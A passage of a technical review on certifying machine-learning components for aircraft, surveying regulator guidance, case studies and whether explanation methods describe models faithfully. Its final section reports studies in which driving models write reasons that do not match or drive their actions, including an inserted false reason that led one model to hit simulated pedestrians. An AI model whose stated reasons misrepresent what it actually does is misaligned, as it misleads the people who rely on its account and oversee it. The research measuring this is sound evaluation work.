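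In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA describes explainability more loosely than in Issue 02, as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The description no longer includes how the model produces those outputs. The paper suggests questions that authorities might put to applicants. Those on assurance cover data, verification, generalization and robustness, and only those on the human role mention explanations. The paper is summary advice to other countries, so it may not reflect any change in EASA's requirements, but it does suggest which evidence the agency considers essential.

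These rules are not yet in force. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and in September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation, was also still to come. EASA's schedule for this phase runs to 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

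### The FAA's measurements of the finished model

The FAA began later, around 2022, and has written much less. Its 2024 roadmap, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize, contains principles instead of objectives. Developers should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, start with low-risk functions and move to riskier ones as experience accumulates. The first approvals will be for frozen models, which the FAA calls "learned" as opposed to "learning" AI. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because designers and developers must remain accountable. Certification will require people to be able to either understand or oversee the system's decisions, and a pilot can oversee an advisory system without knowing how it works.

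When existing methods of showing compliance don't fit a project, the FAA and the applicant agree on one for that project and record it formally in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. Both sides can learn from a real product this way, but the next applicant can't be sure of getting the same terms.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics of a trained model that it wants developers to turn into requirements and support with evidence:

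| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data |
| Behavior | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
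| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs |

The list does not include explanation. The closest item is sensitivity, because some feature attribution methods start by calculating how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. But the FAA wants the amount of change, which an engineer can compare with a limit without interpreting an attribution map.

The FAA defines unintended behavior more narrowly than is usual for conventional software, where the term covers any behavior not specified in the requirements. If a network uses trees to locate a runway inside its design domain, its output counts as intended behavior under the FAA's definition. Engineers would discover the reliance on trees only if the test data happened to include runways without them, or if someone measured the network's sensitivity to that part of the image. EASA's objective on unintended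 behaviors at least includes looking for such problems.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about standards that emphasize the development process over the deployed model. This concern is reasonable at the levels where learned components are now allowed. Level C covers failures that are allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the formula for failure-free testing, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours, which a hundred computers simulating flight at ten times real speed could finish in two weeks. Level A would take ten thousand times as long. Even at level C, the result depends on whether the test data represent real flying, and checking that requires evidence about how the developer collected them, which is part of the process.

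An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), goes beyond the roadmap's preference for existing methods by recommending new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It reviews verification techniques in work done between 2021 and 2024. It also considers run-time assurance (the use of monitors and fallbacks during operation) and calls for more research on real-time monitoring. Its recommendations are advice to the FAA and don't bind applicants.

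### The draft joint standard

Both authorities have been waiting for a new standard, ED-324, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls ARP6983. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. If both authorities accept the standard, it could do for learned components what DO-178C does for software, and a developer could follow one process on both sides of the Atlantic.

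The SAE International and EUROCAE committee presented the seventh draft of its standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), at an FAA meeting in August 2025. The first issue covers only frozen models trained on labeled examples, up to assurance level C. The committee has not agreed on levels A and B. For ground-based air traffic systems, the draft allows one software level that EASA's concept paper excludes, so a developer could follow the standard and still have a component that EASA won't accept.

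Like EASA's, the approach uses a W-shaped process and learning assurance. The developer treats one or more models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, as a single unit called the machine learning constituent. Existing standards for aircraft systems still apply above this unit, and DO-178C still applies to the code below it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer must check that the model's performance is preserved when it is moved to the aircraft's hardware and software. The developer must check this on the integrated system, because tests of individual parts cannot establish it.

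Like EASA, the committee starts from the problem that people can neither directly understand a complex model's design nor trace it to functional needs. It responds by controlling the data and the process, setting performance thresholds, and keeping learned components out of the most critical functions. Explanation plays no part in the presentation's account of how the draft protects safety. The first issue also excludes human factors, which cover most of what EASA means by operational explainability. The committee calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On that view, a network that meets its thresholds by relying on trees is acceptable, unless the data requirements are good enough to expose the flaw.

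SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out in June, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the work program of its half of the committee, schedules a document of supporting information for June 2027. The delay matters most to EASA, which told the committee it needed the standard in time for its rules under the AI Act.

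## On what evidence have learned airborne components been put forward for approval?

Until the rules and standards are finished, developers must agree with an authority on what evidence is acceptable for each project. The best-documented cases, most of them research studies, rely on tests, redundant designs and mathematical proof. None uses an explanation of the model to support a safety claim.

### Approvals and forecasts of approvals

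As of early October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have announced approval of a learned component for use on an aircraft. EASA's expected date for its first approval has slipped more than once. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that the agency's framework would allow it in 2025 to certify a system that assists a person. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gives early 2026 as a possible approval date for a system that detects other aircraft. In an undated article, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to certify a system that warns of runway overruns first and a traffic detection system second. AVweb's coverage of EASA's AI conference in September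 2026 described cockpit systems as demonstrations and named no certified product.

EASA says it already applies its concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the existing rules don't cover. But little of the evidence is public, so outsiders can't tell whether an explanation has influenced any decision. Traffic detection was also the example in a joint study by EASA and the company Daedalean. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, the study covered the role of explainability, but it was research and didn't approve any component.

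### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

The public case closest to an approval is Collins Aerospace's recommended cruise level function, which advises pilots on the best altitudes. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network. The function is at level D because the pilots decide whether to follow its advice. Collins chose it partly because this allowed the company and the FAA to work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

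Collins submitted a white paper on the network's architecture and operational design domain, the origin and preparation of its training data, and the training procedure. Collins also supplied test results for accuracy and reliability. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list no explanation method among this evidence. The FAA agreed that evidence of this kind could show compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment, but does not itself approve a product.

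The FAA did not relax its demands on the network for being only one part of a larger program, but those demands were modest. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by the Collins engineer among those authors, describes level D software as a "black box" that developers test against its requirements. DO-178C has no requirements at this level about unintended functions. For a learned component, Cofer would add only the operational design domain, the training and verification data, and a basic description of the architecture, which is close to what Collins submitted. Collins did not have to replace structural coverage, so the agreement provides little evidence about how to do so.

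Because the conventional algorithm still exists, Collins engineers could also run it on the ground for as many simulated flights as they liked and compare its recommendations with the network's. Most developers of learned components, such as those building a runway camera, have no such source of right answers.

### Runway signs at level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel work through the evidence for a hypothetical system that recognizes airport signs while an aircraft taxis. A network finds each sign in a camera image and classifies it as a mandatory instruction or information. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words. In the level D version, the system reads the sign aloud to the pilots, who can still see it themselves.

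They trained and tested the network mainly on 500 images from a flight simulator, covering four airports in varied weather and at different times of day. They added about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs, and it detected more than 99% of those in the combined test images.

Instead of using conventional traceability, they treated the training images as part of the requirements and had reviewers check them. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, so that a reviewer could confirm that each requirement had tests for both normal and abnormal conditions. They didn't need a substitute for structural coverage, and they didn't offer an explanation of the network. They concluded that a developer could meet all the necessary level D objectives this way.

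At first the network did worse on the test images than on those used for tuning, so the engineers examined the failures. The most common causes were labeling errors and too few training images for some conditions. The engineers could correct both without studying the network's internal values.

The results are weaker evidence than the 99% suggests. If engineers keep correcting a network until it passes, the final score is too optimistic unless the last test uses new images. There are also too few real images: by the 3/N formula, 50 images without an error would support an error rate of no more than 6%, which isn't enough to confirm the 95% requirement. In darkness or poor visibility, a missed sign counts as a pass, so a network that detected nothing would score 100% on those tests. That may be acceptable when the pilots can look out of the window, but not on an aircraft that taxis itself.

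*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead combines all the evidence into a single score, for a level D network that identifies vehicles from surveillance aircraft. Development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management are each scored out of 100, and a weighted average of 80 or more counts as "strong assurance". With equal weights, a developer who scored 95 in three areas and only 35 in verification would reach 80, which seems far too generous. The study is also a rare case in which users' understanding of the model counted. Usability scores were low because people had difficulty interpreting the model's decisions in complex, fast-changing situations.

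### Runway signs at level C

In the level C version of the sign system, the aircraft can warn the crew or brake automatically if, for example, it is about to cross a holding position without permission. DO-178C's objectives on low-level requirements and statement coverage now apply. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, deal with them by adding a second network that differs from the first as much as possible:

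| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes places to look |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |

Different people also developed the two networks. A runtime monitor compares the class that each network gives a sign and the box that each draws around it. It marks the output as invalid if the classes differ or if the area the boxes share is less than 0.32 of the total area they cover together. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that, because the monitor can catch a mistake by either network, each network needs only level D evidence, although the whole system is at level C.

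Of the 23 objectives they analyzed, they met 14 directly and covered another four by testing the trained model instead of the final program. They justified the remaining five, including the traceability of low-level requirements and statement coverage, by the architecture. Redundancy thus replaces structural evidence. The two networks have been shown to be less likely to share an unintended function, but nobody has shown that either is free of them.

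Two networks are less likely to both be wrong than one is to be wrong alone, but how much less likely depends on whether they fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Two simulators are better than one, but both sets of images follow the same list of airports, weather conditions and distances, so both may omit the same situation. If each network makes a mistake on 1% of images, independent networks would both be wrong on one image in 10,000. If a tenth of their mistakes fall on the same images, the figure is one in 1,000. With only two classes of sign, two networks that are both wrong must choose the same class.

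The monitor's limit of 0.32 is also lenient, since two boxes of equal size can be half a width apart and still pass. The engineers chose it to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, but a safety argument would need to establish how large an error is dangerous. When the networks disagree, the system provides no valid sign, so the crew may get no warning at a holding position.

EASA might not accept the argument, because it depends on a kind of reduction in assurance level that the agency does not allow for learned components. The study maps its evidence to EASA's draft guidance, but no authority has ruled on it.

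### Proving how a network behaves

A test covers one input, but formal verification can prove that a network has a property for every input in a given range. Cofer reports that Marabou, a program made for such verification, was used to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network.

An engineer writes the property as limits on the network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier searches the input range for an input that breaks it. Once the verifier assumes a particular on or off state for each rectified linear unit, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard calculation can determine whether any input satisfies them and breaks the property. If no pattern of on and off units allows such an input, the property is proved for the whole input range. Otherwise the verifier returns one, called a counterexample.

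The spoiler network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the property is that the spoilers stay down when B and C are both 0, whatever value A has between 0 and 1. The sums in h₁ and h₂ are then A − 1, which is never positive, so both units are off and y is zero. With the faulty bias, h₁ equals A, and a verifier could return the counterexample A = 1, which is test TFF.

A verifier would also find the Maint_Mode problem that sign-sign coverage missed. If the property is that the spoilers rise whenever A and B are 1, and the engineer doesn't restrict D, the verifier also checks D = 1, even though nobody suspected it. Formal verification can therefore reveal an unintended function that breaks a stated property, even if nobody understands the weights.

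For the Boeing network, Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. But it also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance (MIN_DIST), which Cofer classes as unintended behavior. The result shows where the network goes wrong but not why, and his talk leaves open how to improve the training. He gives no assurance level for the network and reports no decision by an authority.

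Network size is one limit on this method, because each additional unit can double the number of patterns. Verifiers reduce the work by calculating which units must always be on or off within the range. But Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the computation needed by Reluplex, an early verifier of this kind, grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a comparison of verifiers for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete (able to settle every case) and practical for large networks.

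The other limit is what engineers can write down as a property. Distance and direction are inputs to a collision-avoidance network, so "closer than 2,750 meters" is easy to express. Nobody can define "an image containing a runway sign" as a set of limits on pixel values. For a camera, engineers can prove that small changes to a particular image won't change the answer, but that doesn't prove the original answer was right. Even for collision avoidance, proving that the aircraft turns away at one moment doesn't prove that it stays clear for the rest of the encounter.

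Cofer also describes a demonstration in which a runtime monitor guarded a collision-avoidance network. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under both the network's plan and a backup planner's plan, then chose between the plans. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. Such a monitor could catch a fault that nobody found during development, but it needs accurate predictions and enough time for the backup plan to work, and there may not be enough time at minimum distance.

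### A lookup table for the network's mistakes

In some applications, engineers already have the right answer for every case they need. ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, takes its advice from tables that score each possible maneuver in each situation. The tables are too large for current aircraft computers. Even a greatly reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while Christensen and colleagues report that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can store nearly the same advice in much less space, but some of its answers will be wrong.

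A safety net corrects those answers. After training the network, engineers run it on every situation in the original table and put each one it gets wrong, with the right answer, into a smaller table. In flight, the software looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents:

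| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Answers the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size, including the smaller table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On their own, the networks for climbs and descents would be wrong in about 800,000 situations. With the smaller table, the combined system agrees with the original table in all 36.5 million. A less accurate network would need a larger table, but the combined system would be just as correct. The engineers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is normally a serious mistake, but here the networks never have to handle a situation outside that data.

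This is possible because the software rounds each real situation to the nearest one in the table. It treats an intruder 43,000 feet away as if it were 40,000 feet away, and it represents directions in steps of 9 degrees. The original systems interpolate between neighboring entries instead. Engineers must therefore still show that the rounding is safe, but they can study that without knowing anything about the network. An earlier safety net avoided this problem by dividing a restricted set of situations into 304,000 continuous regions. A verifier checked the network's advice throughout each region, and the regions it couldn't confirm went into the table.

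Christensen and colleagues claim that their method meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction, including the one on generalization, because it tests every situation in the table. The argument is convincing for the simplified systems. However, they estimate that the full version of the system for turns would have about 1.2 billion situations per network, compared with about 54,000 in their study. The method cannot work for images, because even the small pictures in the runway sign study contain 49,152 color values each, and nobody could list every combination.

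### Where neither approach is enough

Cofer suggests starting either with functions of low criticality or with networks of low complexity. If the function has low criticality, developers can treat the network as a black box, as in both level D cases. If the network has low complexity, with a few numerical inputs with known limits, he thinks even level A is possible. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended functions by formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Safety nets fit this description, although EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B would still apply to them.

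The level C sign system is too critical for developers to ignore unintended functions, and it has too many possible input images for anyone to check them all. The safety argument depends on its two networks not making the same mistake, but the differences in their design and data can't establish that. Evidence about what each network had learned could help, for example by revealing that both rely on the same background feature. An explanation might provide such evidence if it described the networks accurately.

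## What kinds of explanation exist, and do they describe the model truly?

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, regardless of how convincing people find it. It is easiest to establish when the model is simple enough to read.

### Models that people can read

A decision tree is a learned model that reaches its output through a series of questions. A tree trained on examples of correct spoiler behavior might be equivalent to this code:

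```
if not Armed then Deploy := false
elsif Weight_On_Wheels then Deploy := true
elsif Wheels_Turning then Deploy := true
else Deploy := false
```

An engineer explains an output of the tree by listing the answers that led to it. The list is faithful because those steps are the whole computation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that the tree also supplies a comprehensive set of low-level requirements for the software. Each decision in the tree's code has only one condition, so decision coverage and MC/DC are the same. The four tests for the original routine (TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT) achieve both.

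The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its user doesn't know which ones. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as weight and speed. Her case seems strong for a network that recommends cruising altitudes. It is weaker for a runway camera, because a decision tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels is no easier to understand than a network.

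Some methods extract a decision tree from a trained network. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes one called CRED, which builds the tree from the outputs of the network's units. CRED works only on networks with a single hidden layer, and an extension to deeper networks takes too much computation for image classification.

A developer could compile an extracted tree into code and cover it with MC/DC, but the result is evidence about the aircraft only if the aircraft runs the tree. Suppose the tree was extracted from the spoiler network that responds to Maint_Mode, using only examples in which Maint_Mode was false. The tree then leaves out Maint_Mode, passes every test and reaches full MC/DC. Installing the tree in place of the network would remove the unintended function. But if the aircraft still runs the network and the tree only explains it, the tests have covered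 a program that isn't on the aircraft, and the spoilers can still stay down on landing. The developer could try to prove that the tree and the network always agree, but if the proof succeeded, there would be little reason not to install the tree instead.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

Most explanations of image networks are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the responsibility for one output. Saliency maps are attributions shown as pictures.

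The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. LIME, a surrogate method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attributions.

Other methods compare the input with a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

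IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Starting from the baseline, the program switches the features to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. The Shapley value is the average credit over every possible order. If n is the number of features and v(S) is the output when only the features in set S have their actual values, then

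φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. The factor in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

As an illustration, suppose that a program has two inputs, A and B, both equal to 1, and that the baseline is (0, 0). The program might compute "A and B" or "A or B". The table shows how much credit each input gets:

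| Order of switching | Credit under AND | Credit under OR |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| B, then A | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | A: ½, B: ½ | A: ½, B: ½ |

The explanations are identical, although the programs behave differently. MC/DC for AND requires the tests (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last two give 0 under AND and 1 under OR, so a programmer who typed "or" by mistake would see both fail.

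A better baseline can help. If the program fills in missing inputs with 0 or 1 at random and averages the results, each input's Shapley value is ⅜ under AND and ⅛ under OR. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and the choice can hide an unintended function. Take the spoiler network that learned about Maint_Mode, with A, B and C (Armed, Weight_On_Wheels and Wheels_Turning) equal to 1 and D (Maint_Mode) equal to 0. The network's output is 2, and with an all-zero baseline the attributions are:

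| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | ½ |
| C | 1 | ½ |
| D | −2 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign D zero because D has the same value in the input and the baseline. An engineer who took zero to mean "no effect" would miss the unintended function. The gradient reveals that function here, but it can also be zero for an input that matters. When all four inputs are 0, every unit is off and every gradient is zero, even though the spoilers cannot rise unless the pilots arm them.

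### Explanations that come with a check

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the output, such as "the spoilers would have risen if there had been weight on the wheels". A program searches for a small change with this effect and runs the model on the changed input to confirm it, so the statement is true of the model. An MC/DC pair is the same kind of evidence, but MC/DC requires a pair for every condition, while a counterfactual search can stop at the first change that works. For an image, that change may be faint noise spread over the whole picture, which helps little in understanding how the network recognizes a runway.

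A logic-based explanation identifies inputs that are enough to guarantee the output. The program starts with every input fixed at its actual value. It then frees one input at a time and uses a formal verifier to check whether the output could now change. If it could, the program fixes that input again. The inputs that stay fixed form an irreducible set, because freeing any one of them could change the output. For the Maint_Mode network on test TTFF, the explanation is "Armed is true, Weight_On_Wheels is true and Maint_Mode is false", which exposes the extra condition.

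The guarantee takes a lot of computation, because each step needs a proof and verifiers scale poorly to large networks. For camera images, the explanation might also list thousands of pixels, and the guarantee would have to hold even for images that no camera could produce.

Some researchers use irreducible sets to criticize Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set for the output in question. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have an exact Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables. The effect is easy to reproduce with an invented function of two inputs:

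| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 alone guarantees that output. Yet when missing inputs are filled in at random, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has one of ½. The value for x₁ is 0 because adding x₁ first raises the expected output by ½, adding it after x₂ lowers the expected output by ½, and the two effects cancel.

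Shapley values do correctly divide the difference between the function's average output, ½, and its actual output, 1, under the chosen rule. But a certifier who wants to know what the output depends on could easily mistake them for a measure of that dependence.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for values inside the network that stand for something, then change them to see whether the output responds as expected. In the original spoiler network, the unit h₂ stands for "armed, with the wheels turning". Setting it to zero during test TFT keeps the spoilers down, which supports that description. In test TTT, the spoilers still rise after the same change because h₁ is also on. An experiment on one part can therefore be misleading when another part can produce the same output.

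In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers may train a second model to separate the network's internal values into patterns that are easier to name, but then they must check that the second model is faithful to the network. Even a successful intervention shows only what one part does on the inputs tried. The rest of the network may contain something nobody has looked for.

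### Saliency maps from random networks

People often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights something sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a stricter test. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change.

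Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without training. Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which locates important regions using a late layer of the network, did change.

With Integrated Gradients, a bird in one picture was still recognizable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the pattern of positive and negative attributions lost its relation to the original pattern almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input's shapes appear in the map regardless of the network's weights.

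Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation maps for handwritten digits still highlighted most of each digit, even though the network had not learned to recognize them.

Defenders of saliency maps have responded with better methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two methods so that their maps lose much of the picture's structure when the weights are random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for an image network designed to produce its own maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that randomizing the weights changed the output of every method that left the gradients unmodified,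 including a version of SHAP.

That rerun also suggests that a map could change even if it was never informative, because random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. A program that scattered dots at random, seeded by the weights, would also pass. The test can rule out a bad method, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular map is true.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

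SHAP and Integrated Gradients owe much of their popularity to two mathematical properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its (average) output at the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties can make attributions useless for predicting how a model responds to a change in its input.

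Suppose that two networks turn their only input, visibility on a scale from 0 to 1, into a score. Network P's score rises steadily from 0 to 1. Network Q's score rises from 0 to 2 at half visibility and then falls to 1. At full visibility, with a baseline of zero visibility, any complete method gives visibility an attribution of 1 in both networks, because both scores went from 0 to 1, even though a slight loss of visibility would lower P's score and raise Q's.

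With more inputs, it is still possible to find a network with any chosen behavior near an input and any chosen attribution for a feature, by changing what the network does farther away. Suppose an engineer uses the attribution to decide whether the network responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity the worst-case probability of correctly reporting that there is none. Then

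sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, which is just as good. The theorem applies to any family of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as networks of rectified linear units of reasonable size do.

This is a worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether a feature affected the output and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five datasets of ordinary measurements, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image result may be too harsh, because the experiment treated single pixels as features, while people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map. The choice of baseline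 also affected how well Integrated Gradients did, though nobody could have known in advance which baseline would work better.

The remedy they propose is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose that the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, and that the engineer wants to detect an effect of at least ε when a feature changes by up to δ. With n randomly chosen changes, the probability of detecting it is at least

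1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and this check never reports an effect that doesn't exist. If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five runs give a probability of about 92%. For ten features changing together, however, a probability of 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the trees beside a runway can test this directly by editing the trees out of some images and running the network again, without varying every pixel independently. But the engineer has to suspect the trees first, and a saliency map could help with that even if it is too unreliable to confirm the suspicion or rule it out.

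### Reasons written by a driving model

Some recent driving models give their reasons in words, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck". They are easier to study than aviation systems because researchers can download them and change the text. Alpamayo, a family of models from NVIDIA, receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence and then plans a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part that plans the path also receives the images and recent motion, so it could ignore the stated reason. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) proposes that driving models largely ignore their stated reasons and rely on the car's state and history as shortcuts.

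*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that further training improved the consistency between the model's reasons and its actions by 37%. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is not sufficient, because a model can write a reason that is perfectly consistent with its action while computing its path without using that text.

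In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the stated intentions of ORION, another driving model, with its actions in a simulator and found agreement of 74% to 100%, depending on the situation and distance. They then inserted a reason that ORION had written when braking into a scene with an empty road, and the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds fell by 0.44 meters on average. The meaning of the text did not cause this change, since shuffling the words into nonsense reduced the distance by almost the same amount, 0.43 meters, and replacing them with the word "depicts" repeated reduced it by 0.85 meters.

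The meaning of the reasoning text did affect how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle traveled about 20 meters less in 5.9 seconds. When they inserted the false reason that the road was clear, the model hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, although it always stopped for a stationary car. Alpamayo had learned from real roads, so the unfamiliar simulator images may have made it depend more on the text than it normally would.

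*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real driving instead. It changed the meaning of each model's reason and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, to exclude reactions to wording alone. For Alpamayo 1.5, changes in meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking out the cameras. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, the average was about 3%, compared with 16% for deleting the text or replacing it with filler. These results broadly agree with the simulator study, but suggest that text has only a modest influence on Alpamayo on familiar roads.

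Manalu and colleagues also checked the original reasons. Alpamayo 1.5 stated a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71. This figure may understate how often the path matched the stated move, because the check used the sideways position of the path's endpoint. A car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) manually compared the reason with the path in 150 outputs from the same model, using scenes reconstructed from real drives. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a mismatch is a useful warning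 of an unsafe path. A match is much weaker evidence, because ORION's reasons matched its actions without determining them.

A model can also describe the scene well without planning a path that fits the description. When Manalu and colleagues edited an important object out of the images, the models stopped mentioning it, but their new paths did not always match their new reasons. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at planning a path for the changed scene.

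Training may strengthen the link between reasons and actions. Inserted reasons had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5, which had received additional training to align its text with its actions, as on Alpamayo R1. But similar training can weaken this link in language models, according to *RFEval* (2026). Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for keeping its observations, reasons and actions consistent, and it responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes. However, they had already shown that consistency is insufficient.

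*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) takes a different approach and gives the written statements a defined function. A separate component checks each stated fact against the scene, and engineers can trace each of its interventions to the statement that caused it. This explains why the component intervened, but nobody has explained why the planner, which is still a network, draws the path it does.

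## Do explanations find faults that tests miss?

Even an unreliable saliency map can lead an engineer to a fault that no test exposed. Some discoveries of this kind have been striking, but experiments with planted faults are less encouraging.

### A fault that the test images shared

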